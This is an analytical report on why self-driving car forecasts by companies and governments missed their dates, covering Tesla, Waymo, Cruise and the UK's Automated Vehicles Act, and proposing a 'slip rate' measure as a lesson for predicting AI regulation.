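# What failed self-driving forecasts teach about predicting AI regulation

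## What the forecasts were about and how to score them

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for some or all of a journey. Google began the best-known project to build one in 2009, and that project is now Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. From about 2012, carmakers, technology firms, transport ministries and law firms predicted when such cars would arrive and when laws would govern them. Most of those predictions missed their dates. People now predict dates for artificial intelligence laws in much the same way, and some of those dates have already moved. The record of self-driving forecasts is longer, and readers can check much of it against events.

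Checking the forecasts takes some care, though, because two people who both said "self-driving cars by 2020" may have meant events a decade apart.

### Levels, limits and the human on board

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which published its scale of driving automation, J3016, in 2014. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and the human does less at each higher level.

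- Level 0: the human does all the driving, though the car may sound warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls the speed, as adaptive cruise control does.
- Level 2: the system does both, while the human watches the road the whole time and remains the driver.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving under set conditions. The human may look away but must take over on request.
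- Level 4: the system does all the driving within set limits and brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong. It needs no human.
- Level 5: the system can drive anywhere, and in any conditions, that a competent human driver could manage.

A level describes the job the maker designed the system to do, regardless of how well the system performs. A car that drives a thousand miles without a mistake is still at level 2 if its maker requires somebody to watch the road.

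At level 4, nearly everything depends on the "set limits", which engineers call the operational design domain: the places, roads, speeds and weather in which the system can drive itself. A company could truthfully announce level 4 with one car on one mile of quiet street in dry weather, so a forecast of "level 4 by 2021" means little unless it specifies the domain. Domains also grow unevenly, and they can shrink. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes five service areas expanding within a single week of October. Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring of 2026 and resumed at the end of July, more than two months later (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It stopped again in November after a California ban (AFP, 2026, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California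 ban*).

The other distinction is between supervised and driverless services. In a supervised service, the car steers itself while a human on board stands ready to take over. A driverless service runs on public roads with no human in the vehicle who is responsible for driving it. Companies and newspapers use "robotaxi" for both, so outsiders sometimes have to work out which one they are looking at. In August 2026, for example, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could report only that the Austin cars appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

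This report counts a car as driverless if nobody inside it is responsible for the driving, even if people help it remotely. Waymo's remote staff helped its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides, according to Hubbard's account of the state regulator's data. If a forecaster meant "no human labour", those cars would not count.

### Four events that people call arrival

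The easiest milestone to reach is a first driverless ride. It takes one passenger and one car on a public road, and the engineers can pick the route and the day. It is a technical achievement, but a company can take years to get past it.

A paid service in one city is much harder, because strangers choose the destinations and the cars have to run every day. Its start date can still be unclear. According to the 4 August entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the company took nearly 150,000 riders from an interest list in Dallas, starting in February, and opened the service to everyone in August. Driverless testing on the city's freeways had not yet begun. A forecast of Waymo's arrival in Dallas could be scored against either month, and the six months between them are longer than some of the misses a forecaster would want to measure. The interval is getting shorter. In San Diego and Tampa,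 the company let in its first public riders at the start of September and everyone else by 14 October, the date of a later entry in *From the road* (2026).

Service at scale has no natural threshold, so we have to choose one. A workable choice is a driverless service that gives several hundred thousand rides a week across several cities. Waymo had passed that threshold by February 2026, when it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It would not yet meet a threshold that also required profit. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

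Many members of the public understood the forecasts to be about a self-driving car that anyone could buy. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, shows how a company could satisfy the wording of such a forecast without fulfilling its intent. Tesla says the car may reach customers by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026) objects in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that buyers would not be able to use it. The sensible test is whether a private owner can buy the car and have it drive them somewhere.

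Forecasting tournaments deal with this problem by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened, before anyone makes a forecast. Hardly any of the public statements about self-driving cars came with such criteria. Anyone scoring them now has to supply the criteria and should say which of the four events they took the speaker to mean.

### The stages of a law

"Regulated by 2027" is just as loose, because it could refer to any of several stages. A law begins as a proposal, when a government publishes a plan or a legislator introduces a bill, and in many legislatures most bills get no further. Enactment, when a bill becomes law, may have no immediate effect, because the legislature often leaves ministers or agencies to write secondary legislation that sets the technical standards, forms, fees and who has to comply. A duty binds those it covers from its application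 date. In Britain, a separate legal step called commencement brings each part of an enacted law into force, and ministers usually decide when to take it.

The final step is the law's first use or enforcement. If the law permits something, such as carrying passengers in driverless cars, this is when a company first does it under the new rules. If the law restricts something, this is when a regulator first demands documents, orders a change or imposes a fine.

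The stages do not always come in the same order. A legislature can write an application date into the act itself, and that date can arrive before the agency has finished the secondary legislation, which leaves companies with a duty but no instructions for meeting it. The legislature can also amend the date before it arrives. Different people control each stage: legislators vote, civil servants draft, and regulators hire staff and open cases. A forecaster who understands the politics of the vote may therefore know nothing about the drafting. Suppose a country enacts an AI law in 2026 whose main duties apply from 2029. A forecast of "regulated by 2027" would be right about enactment but two years early on application.

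### Predictions, targets, promises and permissions

A prediction is a statement that something will happen by a certain time. It fails if the thing does not happen, provided the wording allows it to fail. *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that China's robotaxi fleet "could" reach a million vehicles by 2035. No fleet size in 2035 would contradict that estimate. It could be scored if it used "will" or included a probability.

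A target is a date the speaker is working towards. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, plans to start robotaxi operations in 2027, and Waymo said in February 2026 that new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year. By 30 October, Hong found, Waymo was operating in 15 US cities in total. Managers often deliberately set early targets to hurry their staff and impress investors, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed prediction. But a minister or an insurer who planned around the target used it as a prediction, so it seems fair to score it as one while recording that it was a target.

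Conditional promises are harder to score. Lyft, a ride-hailing company, and Baidu, a Chinese technology group, want to offer public rides in London in 2027 in cars with no driver aboard, but their trials there still carry safety staff and the goal depends on regulatory approval, according to EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026). If approval comes in time and they don't offer the rides, they have broken their promise. If approval never comes, they can say the condition failed and they were never wrong. But naming 2027 only makes sense if they expect approval by then, so the promise implies a forecast about the regulator. That forecast deserves its own score, and it is the part most relevant to predicting regulation.

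A legal permission is not a forecast, because it cannot turn out to be false. In mid-August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, approved a Waymo expansion covering 18 counties. Waymo's next filing listed 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796. The commission redacts the number of trips in each tract, and Waymo had said the rollout would be gradual, so Hubbard treats the larger area as a statement of intent and not as growth. Readers make a mistake when they take "may operate" to mean "will operate", and it is easy to make the same mistake with a law that allows driverless cars in general.

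### The slip rate

The simplest score is the miss, which is the date the event happened minus the date the forecaster gave. If the event has not happened yet, we know only the minimum miss. For example, a forecast of "by the end of 2020" is off by at least six years if the event has not happened by the end of 2026. If a forecaster gave only a year, the most lenient convention is to count it as 31 December.

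When the same person or company forecasts the same event more than once, a second measure is available, and it works before the event has happened:

slip rate = (new date − old date) ÷ (time between the two forecasts)

A hypothetical company says in January 2020 that it will open a driverless service in January 2022. In January 2022 it changes the date to January 2023. The date has moved back one year in two years, so the slip rate is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. If the company had changed the date to January 2024 instead, the rate would be 2 ÷ 2, or 1, and the service would still be two years away. A rate above 1 means the forecast opening is getting further away, a rate of 0 means the company has kept to its date, and a negative rate means it has brought the date forward.

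The slip rate also gives a crude correction. If the remaining time is R and the slip rate stays at s, each year that passes brings the event only 1 − s years nearer, so the wait is R ÷ (1 − s). In January 2022 the invented company has one year to go. With s at 0.5 the wait becomes two years, which moves the expected arrival from January 2023 to January 2024. The expected wait grows without limit as s approaches 1. At 1 or above the formula gives no arrival date, which is a reason to distrust the stated date but doesn't prove that the event will never come. Slip rates change, and they can fall quickly once the hard part of a project is over.

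The measure is easy to misuse. Both forecasts have to concern the same event, because a change of subject can look like a delay or hide one. A company that first promises a car anyone can buy and later promises a paid service in one city may look punctual when it has lowered its aim. Short gaps between forecasts can also exaggerate the rate. A three-month postponement announced four weeks after the previous forecast gives a rate above 3, but that rate is based on only those four weeks.

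### Driverless services in December 2026

Waymo is well ahead in the United States. Hong gives 15 cities at the end of October, with 15 more that the company lists as "up next". Such counts depend on where one city ends and another begins. After the same launches in early September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. The firmest ride figures, from the California regulator, show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week, excluding rides in other states. That is 50% more than a year earlier, though the third-quarter total of 4.08 million rides was 3% below the second quarter's. Tesla is a distant second. On 2 November, Fort Worth became its seventh city without a safety monitor in the car, after Austin, Dallas, Houston,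 Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Chinese news item *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026). Another Chinese news item, *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务已在美国8个城市运营* (界面新闻, 2026), counts eight cities in total across Texas, Florida and California. The seven monitor-free cities are all in Texas and Florida, so the eighth must be in California, where the cars presumably still have a human on board. Tesla reports miles rather than rides, with over one million driven without monitors by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), and more than 10 million "autonomous" miles by 2 December. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not establish whether the larger number includes supervised driving, and compares it with more than 200 million for Waymo.

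Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi business, is the largest operator outside the United States for which there are autumn figures. It is also the biggest in China, where it competes with WeRide, Pony.ai and Momenta. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of Baidu's third-quarter results, Apollo Go was operating or testing in 30 cities by October, so fewer than 30 have a driverless service open to the public. During the quarter, Baidu doubled the fleet of its commercial driverless service in Dubai, and driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% from the quarter before. In Hong Kong, the company is still testing driverless cars on the airport island. The summary gives no ride total, but it reports about 34 million autonomous kilometres for the quarter. Waymo's Californian fleet alone drove more, at 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres), 47.9% of them with no rider aboard.

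## What companies promised and what they delivered

Companies began announcing dates for driverless cars in 2012, and they announced the most in 2016. That year, BMW, Ford, Hyundai, Lyft, Renault-Nissan and Volvo each chose 2020 or 2021 for at least their first step. *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, Emerj's survey of eleven large carmakers, collects many of these statements. It was written around 2019, when executives had begun to back away from their dates but most of the deadlines had not yet passed.

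The table below lists 16 forecasts in chronological order. Where possible, it follows the speaker's own statement, because retellings are often bolder. In 2013, for example, Carlos Ghosn committed Nissan to being ready to introduce self-driving cars by 2020, and later accounts turned this into a promise that customers could buy them. Most of the forecasts are well-known failures, and those from Honda, Toyota's Gill Pratt and Waymo are included for balance, so the table is not a random sample.

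| Who, where and when | Event promised | Deadline | State at the deadline | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan; press release, August 2013 | Nissan ready to introduce self-driving cars | End of 2020 | Hands-off motorway steering, driver responsible | Driver still responsible |
| Chris Urmson, Google; TED talk, March 2015 | His son, then 11, would not need a driving licence at 16 | About September 2019 | Waymo served a limited group near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers | Driverless Waymo rides in 15 US cities |
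| Elon Musk, Tesla; magazine interview, December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | December 2017 | Level 2 | Level 2 in customers' cars |
| Baidu; public statement, January 2016 | Large numbers of self-driving cars on the road | January 2019 | Tests with safety drivers | Driverless paid services in several cities |
| BMW, Intel and Mobileye; joint announcement, July 2016 | Highly and fully automated cars in series production | End of 2021 | Level 2 | Level 3 reached buyers in 2024; no level 4 |
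| Håkan Samuelsson, Volvo; interview, July 2016 | A car that drives itself on motorways | End of 2021 | None on sale | None on sale |
| John Zimmer, Lyft; essay, September 2016 | Driverless cars give most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Human drivers gave nearly all rides | Human drivers still give most |
| Mark Fields, Ford; television interview, January 2017 | Level 4 car without wheel or pedals, in a set area | End of 2021 | Test rides with safety staff | Ford gave up in 2022 |
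| Gill Pratt, Toyota; speech, around January 2017 | Several companies run level 4 cars in limited areas | About January 2027 | Came true early | Waymo, Baidu and Tesla all do so |
| Honda; company announcement, June 2017 | Level 3 driving on motorways | End of 2020 | Government approval, no customer cars | 100 cars, on lease from March 2021 |
| General Motors (GM); investor presentation, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | End of 2019 | Tests with safety drivers | Small service from 2022; GM closed it |
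| Uber; supply deal with Volvo, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos | End of 2021 | Uber had sold its self-driving unit | Uber offers rides in other firms' driverless cars |
| Elon Musk; investor event, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis, driverless | End of 2020 | None | Driverless in eight cities, far below a million |
| Elon Musk; earnings call, October 2024 | Driverless Teslas give paid rides | End of 2025 | Paid rides with a human monitor aboard | Eight cities without monitors |
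| Elon Musk; earnings call, July 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population | End of 2025 | Supervised service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless in areas with about a tenth of the population |
| Waymo; year-end review, December 2025 | A million driverless rides a week | End of 2026 | Not yet due | 500,000 a week in spring 2026 |

### How far the dates missed

In October 2015, a Google car with no steering wheel carried Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin with nobody else on board. Nobody in the table promised a first driverless ride, which had already happened when most of them spoke. The next ten years went into everything beyond that technical achievement.

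The companies that persisted started a paid driverless service in one city less than three years late. Tesla said it would give paid driverless rides during 2025. Its Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August 2026, which would make it at most eight months late. Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, two and a half years after the end of its target year, 2019. Ford never opened a driverless service.

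Scale took longer. On a generous standard, any company's service fulfils a forecast, and 250,000 rides a week counts as scale. Waymo reached that figure in April 2025, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By that standard, GM's date was more than five years early, Musk's date for a million robotaxis more than four, and the Lyft and Uber dates more than three. Baidu reached 250,000 weekly rides by itself in October 2025, nearly seven years after its deadline. The median delay for the five forecasts is a little over four years. On a stricter standard, which requires each company to have done what it promised, only Baidu passes.

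No carmaker in the table yet sells a private car that can drive its owner somewhere without supervision, so their delays are still growing. Volvo and BMW are already about five years late, Nissan six and Tesla nine. The sample is small and the promises were vague, so I would not read much into the difference between four years and five. I am more confident that companies came closest to their forecasts when they could choose the streets and the riders, and did worst when the car had to work for whoever bought it.

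Urmson's promise is hard to score this way. He told his audience that he and his team were committed to making sure his son would not need a licence, which is a target rather than a forecast. He also did not say whether the boy would own the car or hail it. A sixteen-year-old might now manage without a licence in a city with Waymo, but would not in a small town.

### Late, narrower or abandoned

GM had forecast a large self-driving service in dense cities, but the one it delivered was much smaller. It bought Cruise for $581 million in 2016, and in early 2017 Reuters reported a rumoured plan to put thousands of self-driving electric cars into service with Lyft in 2018. By 2019, according to Emerj, Cruise had postponed the launch beyond the end of that year because Dan Ammann, then its chief executive, wanted many more test miles. When California let Cruise charge for driverless rides in 2022,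 the permit covered 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain or fog.

Baidu's outcome was late but not especially narrow, while BMW's was both late and narrow. BMW's head of automated driving had treated level 3 as the safe part of the 2021 goal and thought level 4 or 5 was also possible by then. The company delivered level 3 about two years late.

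Fields had limited Ford's planned 2021 car to a "predefined area", though headlines tended to drop the limit. In early 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, said Ford had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", but he kept the 2021 date and warned that the uses would be narrow. Less than a week later, Ford said it would have 100 autonomous vehicles on the road by the end of the year. In October 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company building its system, and moved the effort to driver assistance.

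Uber and Lyft gave up building self-driving cars but still planned to offer rides in them. Uber sold its unit to Aurora, a self-driving truck developer, in December 2020. Lyft sold its own to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, the year in which Zimmer had expected driverless cars to give most Lyft rides. He had also expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo now provides some of its driverless rides in partnership with Uber. Baidu is testing on public roads in London with both Uber and Lyft, according to 杨.

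In a less noticed case, Daimler and BMW agreed in 2019 to develop level 4 cars together for sale in 2024, then suspended the work in 2020.

### Tesla's moving date

Tesla has forecast the same event, a customer's car that drives itself without supervision, often enough to show the slip rate. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In December 2020 he was extremely confident of reaching level 5 in 2021. In July 2023 he thought level 4 or 5 would come later that year. In October 2026 Tesla forecast the middle of 2027, and Dow noted the change from the usual "end of next year".

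Between the first and last of these statements, 10.8 years passed and the date moved back by about 9.5 years, a slip rate of 9.5 ÷ 10.8, or 0.88. In October 2026, Tesla estimated that it had roughly 0.7 years to go. Dividing that by 1 − 0.88 gives a wait of between five and six years, with arrival in 2032. Counting only from July 2023, the date moved back 3.5 years in 3.25 years. That rate is slightly above 1, so the formula gives no arrival date.

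The 2032 forecast is probably too late. Tesla now runs taxis in eight cities (San Antonio joined in November) with nobody on board to supervise them. It could not do this when it made any of the earlier statements, and slip rates tend to fall once a company has something working. However, Tesla chooses where its taxis go, while owners will expect their cars to cope wherever they live.

The robotaxi dates slipped in much the same way. In April 2019 Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis the next year, and he repeated the claim that October. By April 2020 he spoke of operating in some markets in 2021. He had also promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. That didn't happen, and in May 2019 he promised it again for that year.

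Musk repeatedly named regulators as the last obstacle. In 2015 he predicted that their approval would take one to three years after the cars were ready, and in 2016 he predicted at least one year. In January 2019 he expected Tesla to finish its part that year, leaving only regulatory approval. Anyone relying on these statements would have got the order wrong in Texas, where Tesla ran its first driverless taxis. The state had legalised such cars in 2017, years before Tesla had them ready.

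Tesla has met some of its deadlines. It added the Cybercab to its Austin fleet in September 2026, on schedule according to *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (Jewiss, 2026), though the launch was quiet and came with a catch for would-be buyers. Federal safety regulators immediately opened a probe, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026).

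### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an employee in the driver's seat. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators later found that the system had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but had not classified her correctly, and that the employee had been looking at a phone.

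The crash came four months after Uber announced its plan for 24,000 Volvos. Uber stopped its road tests everywhere, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state. It closed its Arizona operation in May and resumed road tests in Pittsburgh that December, with a much smaller programme and two employees in each car. Two years later it sold its self-driving unit.

The effect of the Tempe crash on other companies is harder to measure. Toyota paused its American road tests. Waymo opened a paid service with safety drivers in the Phoenix suburbs in December 2018, and removed the drivers for the general public in October 2020. Ammann said in 2019 that "move fast and break things" did not suit safety-critical systems, and Emerj sees carmakers generally starting to present themselves as safety first that year. The crash surely contributed to that change. But Ammann was also asking for more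 test miles, and Hackett blamed the complexity of the problem, so the simpler explanation for the change is that the cars were not ready and the crash made this easier to admit.

Cruise was already running a driverless service when, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of its driverless cars. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about twenty feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November.

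Changing Lanes' *Contra Pueyo on Robotaxis* (2025), a newsletter essay on why robotaxis will spread slowly, blames Cruise's shutdown on this one crash and the company's handling of it. It says the crash also made Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, more cautious. GM had spent more than $10 billion by the time it stopped funding Cruise's service in December 2024, and it gave other reasons for stopping: the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. I think the crash ended Cruise's revenue and lost it the benefit of the doubt when GM was already tired of funding it.

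Waymo kept operating under the same Californian regulators. It moved into Los Angeles in early 2024, and eighteen months after the Cruise crash it was giving 250,000 rides a week across its cities. Each crash ruined the plans of the company involved, but the leading company carried on. Forecasters should therefore give crashes less weight in forecasts of when the first company will do X than in forecasts about a particular firm.

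### Dates that held, and people who warned

Honda nearly met its forecast, releasing its car about two months late. In 2017 it aimed for a level 3 car on motorways by 2020. The Japanese government approved the car in November 2020, and Honda released it in March 2021. Emerj had thought the goal might be "too lofty", but Honda had kept the task small. It made 100 of the cars, all for lease, and the system took over only in slow motorway traffic.

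Sergio Marchionne, who ran Fiat Chrysler, suspected in 2016 that some self-driving cars could be on the road by 2021. By then Waymo was running driverless taxis near Phoenix, using Chrysler minivans. Urmson also came closer on his second attempt. He left Google in 2016 and co-founded Aurora, which in 2024 expected to launch driverless freight late that year and launched it at the end of April 2025. The truck's manufacturer soon asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat.

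Pratt, who led the Toyota Research Institute, gave the best-known warning. He said that nobody in the car or software industries was close to true level 5, and added, "We are not even close." Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* rightly presents this as realism from an industry insider. Pratt also made a positive forecast, which gets much less attention, that several companies would very likely have level 4 cars operating in specific areas within a decade. The warning and the forecast were both right. Unlike most of his contemporaries, he clearly distinguished a limited service from a car that can go anywhere.

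Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) put the company "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In the spring of 2026 it was giving 500,000, roughly 330,000 of them in California by Hubbard's figures. California had grown to only 357,000 by September. If it stays at that level, the other states would need about 640,000 for Waymo to reach a million, nearly four times their spring total. Waymo has opened several cities since the spring, and the title of Herger's September breakdown gives a figure of four million trips a month, or about 920,000 a week, with a question mark. A small miss seems more likely than a hit, but Waymo would still have come far closer to its target than anyone who promised large-scale service in 2016.

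Waymo's other target for the year, more than 20 additional cities, is ambiguous. Waymo (2026) wrote of "laying the groundwork" for operations there in 2026, which could mean that operations would start that year or only that preparations would take place. At the end of October, Waymo was well behind on the first reading but almost certain to meet the second.

### What lists of failed forecasts leave out

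The compilations of missed self-driving predictions that circulate widely online are poor evidence that nobody can forecast this technology, though people cite them as proof. Compilers usually pick forecasts because they were bold and turned out to be wrong. In one long compilation that runs from 2012 to 2024, Tesla accounts for more than half of about 95 entries, and many of those are Musk repeating the same promise a few months later. The number of entries therefore reflects how often Musk talks about self-driving cars at least as much as how well companies forecast.

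A fairer test picks the companies before looking at the results. Emerj did this more or less by accident when it chose eleven carmakers for their size and recorded their target dates, most of which had not yet passed. Fiat Chrysler's forecast came true, and Honda's came true within about two months of its target date. Toyota had hoped for highway products in 2020 and released one in April 2021, although the driver remained responsible for it. The other eight missed, BMW by about two years even on the easier half of its goal. Three out of eleven is a bad record, but it is much better than the compilations suggest, and all three successful forecasts were modest.

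Forecasts with distant dates also get overlooked because they can't be judged yet. In 2013 the Insurance Information Institute, an American industry body, expected truly autonomous vehicles to populate US roads in 15 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2033. A Hyundai engineer said in 2016 that the company was aiming for self-driving on highways in 2020 and in cities in 2030. Hyundai missed the highway target, and the city target is still more than three years away.

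The missing errors also include forecasts that were too pessimistic. In March 2023 the research firm GlobalData said meaningful deployments of fully self-driving vehicles might not begin until closer to 2035. About two years later, Waymo was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week. If that counts as meaningful deployment, GlobalData was wrong by about ten years, a larger error than any in the table.

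## Government dates in Britain, Germany and Japan

Ministers also gave dates for the arrival of driverless cars, although they could change only the law and depended on companies to supply the cars. Britain has the most useful record, because its governments gave dates six times between November 2017 and May 2026 and published most of the steps in between. Germany and Japan legalised level 4 vehicles years before Britain did, so it is possible to see how much service follows legalisation.

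### Six British announcements

In November 2017 Philip Hammond, then Britain's finance minister, told the BBC the objective was to have "fully driverless cars" in use by 2021, with no safety attendant on board. He also admitted that he had not yet used a driverless car, according to BBC News' *Hammond* (2017). He backed the date with a small measure in his Budget later that week, which would let developers apply to test driverless vehicles on public roads. Jaguar Land Rover, the country's biggest carmaker, had just begun tests in Coventry with a human on board.

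The date passed without any such cars. In August 2022 the transport secretary, Grant Shapps, announced plans for a "wider rollout" by 2025. The laws for it would come "when parliamentary time allows", with no date set. The UK government's *Self-driving revolution to boost economy and improve road safety* (2022) also said that cars able to drive themselves on motorways could go on sale within a year, but none did.

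The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* became law on 20 May 2024, when Conservative ministers said self-driving vehicles could be on the roads by 2026. Labour won the general election that July, and in May 2025 the new government changed the date to the second half of 2027. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*, a page dating from February 2025, also gives 2027 as the date for implementing the whole Act.

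In June 2025 Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, brought pilots of taxi- and bus-like services forward by a year, to spring 2026. Companies would be able to run them without a safety driver, but private buyers would still have to wait for the full Act. The Department for Transport's *Driving Innovation* (2025) said that the full Act "becomes law" in the second half of 2027, although it had already been law for more than a year. The department meant that the remaining provisions would apply from then. Newspaper readers are likely to confuse enactment with application too.

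| Announced | Event | Date given | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Fully driverless cars in use | 2021 | Nearly five years late |
| August 2022 | Cars on sale that drive themselves on motorways | August 2023 | Over three years late |
| August 2022 | Wider rollout under new laws | 2025 | Act passed in 2024; no rollout |
| May 2024 | Self-driving vehicles on the roads | 2026 | Supervised cars only |
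| May 2025 | Act fully in force | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due |
| June 2025 | Pilots without a safety driver | Spring 2026 | Companies can apply; no driverless rides |
| May 2026 | Public can book self-driving journeys | End of 2026 | Supervised rides only |

Between November 2017 and May 2025, the government's main date slipped six years, from the end of 2021 to the end of 2027. That is a slip rate of 6 ÷ 7.5, or 0.8 years per year. In May 2025 the government's stated wait was about 2.6 years. If the date keeps slipping at the same rate, the actual wait will be 2.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 13 years, with arrival in 2038.

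That answer is implausibly late and unstable. The government has kept to the second half of 2027 since May 2025, and that was still the date when Wright (2026) described the timetable in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of ‘robotaxi’ rollout* in October 2026. Extending the calculation to that month lowers the rate to 6 ÷ 8.9, or 0.67, and brings the corrected date forward to the middle of 2030. The rate between successive announcements was 0.84, then 0.57, then 1, before the date stopped moving. It is encouraging that the date has held for seventeen months, but departments often keep a date until shortly before they miss it.

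The calculation also compares two different events. Hammond meant cars in use, whereas 2027 is the date for a complete set of laws, and a company will still need approval under them before anyone can ride. However, the pilots could put a few driverless cars on the road before the full Act applies.

The British government's forecast of the industry's benefits grew even as the expected start date moved back. In 2017 it expected the industry to be worth £28 billion to the economy and support 27,000 jobs by 2035. By June 2025 it expected £42 billion and 38,000 jobs by the same year, even though the industry would start six years later. The two estimates may define the industry differently. Otherwise it is hard to see why a six-year delay would make the industry 50% larger.

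### What lay between the Act and a permit

Hammond chose his date before anyone had worked out what legal changes would be needed. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that advise on law reform, to do this. They consulted the public three times and published their joint report on 25 January 2022, less than four weeks after Hammond's deadline.

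One of the Law Commissions' recommendations still affects who issues permits for driverless services in London. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licenses taxis and private hire cars, the category that includes Uber. The Law Commissions found such categories ill-suited to vehicles with no driver. A car club lends a car to a customer who drives it, and a private hire firm supplies a car with a driver, but a car that drives itself could belong to either category. They also wanted one body to build expertise and apply the same safety standards everywhere. Parliament followed their advice, so the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), a national body, issues permits for automated passenger services, and TfL can only give or refuse its consent. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from the Department for Transport to the London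 Assembly, explains this history and says the department has no plans to change the roles.

After enactment, ministers still had to write the detailed rules and bring the Act into force in stages. The UK government's *Automated passenger services (APS) permitting scheme consultation* (2025) opened fourteen months after enactment, on 21 July 2025, and closed that September with 169 responses. The roads minister, Lightwood, put the regulations before Parliament another seven months later. In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), he reported that the consultation had led to one change in the regulations, which widened the information that emergency services could receive. Part 5 of the Act, which covers permits, came into force on 15 May 2026, five days short of two years after enactment.

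Even then, ministers held back the section that provides civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026). The DVSA can therefore grant, suspend or withdraw a permit, but cannot yet impose those sanctions on companies.

The department met its accelerated date by starting one part of the Act early and borrowing older powers for the rest. The Act's own system for authorising vehicles is not ready. In the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials therefore told applicants to seek three separate approvals:

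- a vehicle special order, under a 1988 law, which exempts the car from rules it cannot obey, such as the one against leaving a motor vehicle unattended;
- a listing as a self-driving vehicle, under a 2018 law;
- a permit for the passenger service, under the 2024 Act.

Applicants have to show that the system, with nobody monitoring it, drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Officials planned to judge parts of that evidence against a United Nations regulation that was still a draft when they published the guidance. They also warned that vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls were unlikely to get ordinary vehicle approval yet, which would probably keep out a car like Tesla's Cybercab. Successful applicants get permits for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger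 Services) Regulations* (2026), although the rules allow up to five years.

The rest of the Act needs much more drafting. Officials have to settle how to authorise vehicles, investigate incidents, monitor cars in use and stop companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving. The safety standard itself will be in a Statement of Safety Principles. The department asked for evidence on it in June 2025, and industry bodies were still commenting on a draft in September 2026. One of them, ITS UK, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The permit scheme took effect about ten months after its consultation began. At that pace, rules put out for consultation at the end of 2026 would start in the autumn of 2027, so the official date is possible but leaves little room for delay.

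### London's cars with drivers

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers in London. Anyone who ordered an ordinary Uber might get one of Wayve's cars at no extra cost, and could refuse it. Wayve (2026) described the rides as both autonomous and supervised. *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) reports that the service had 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers.

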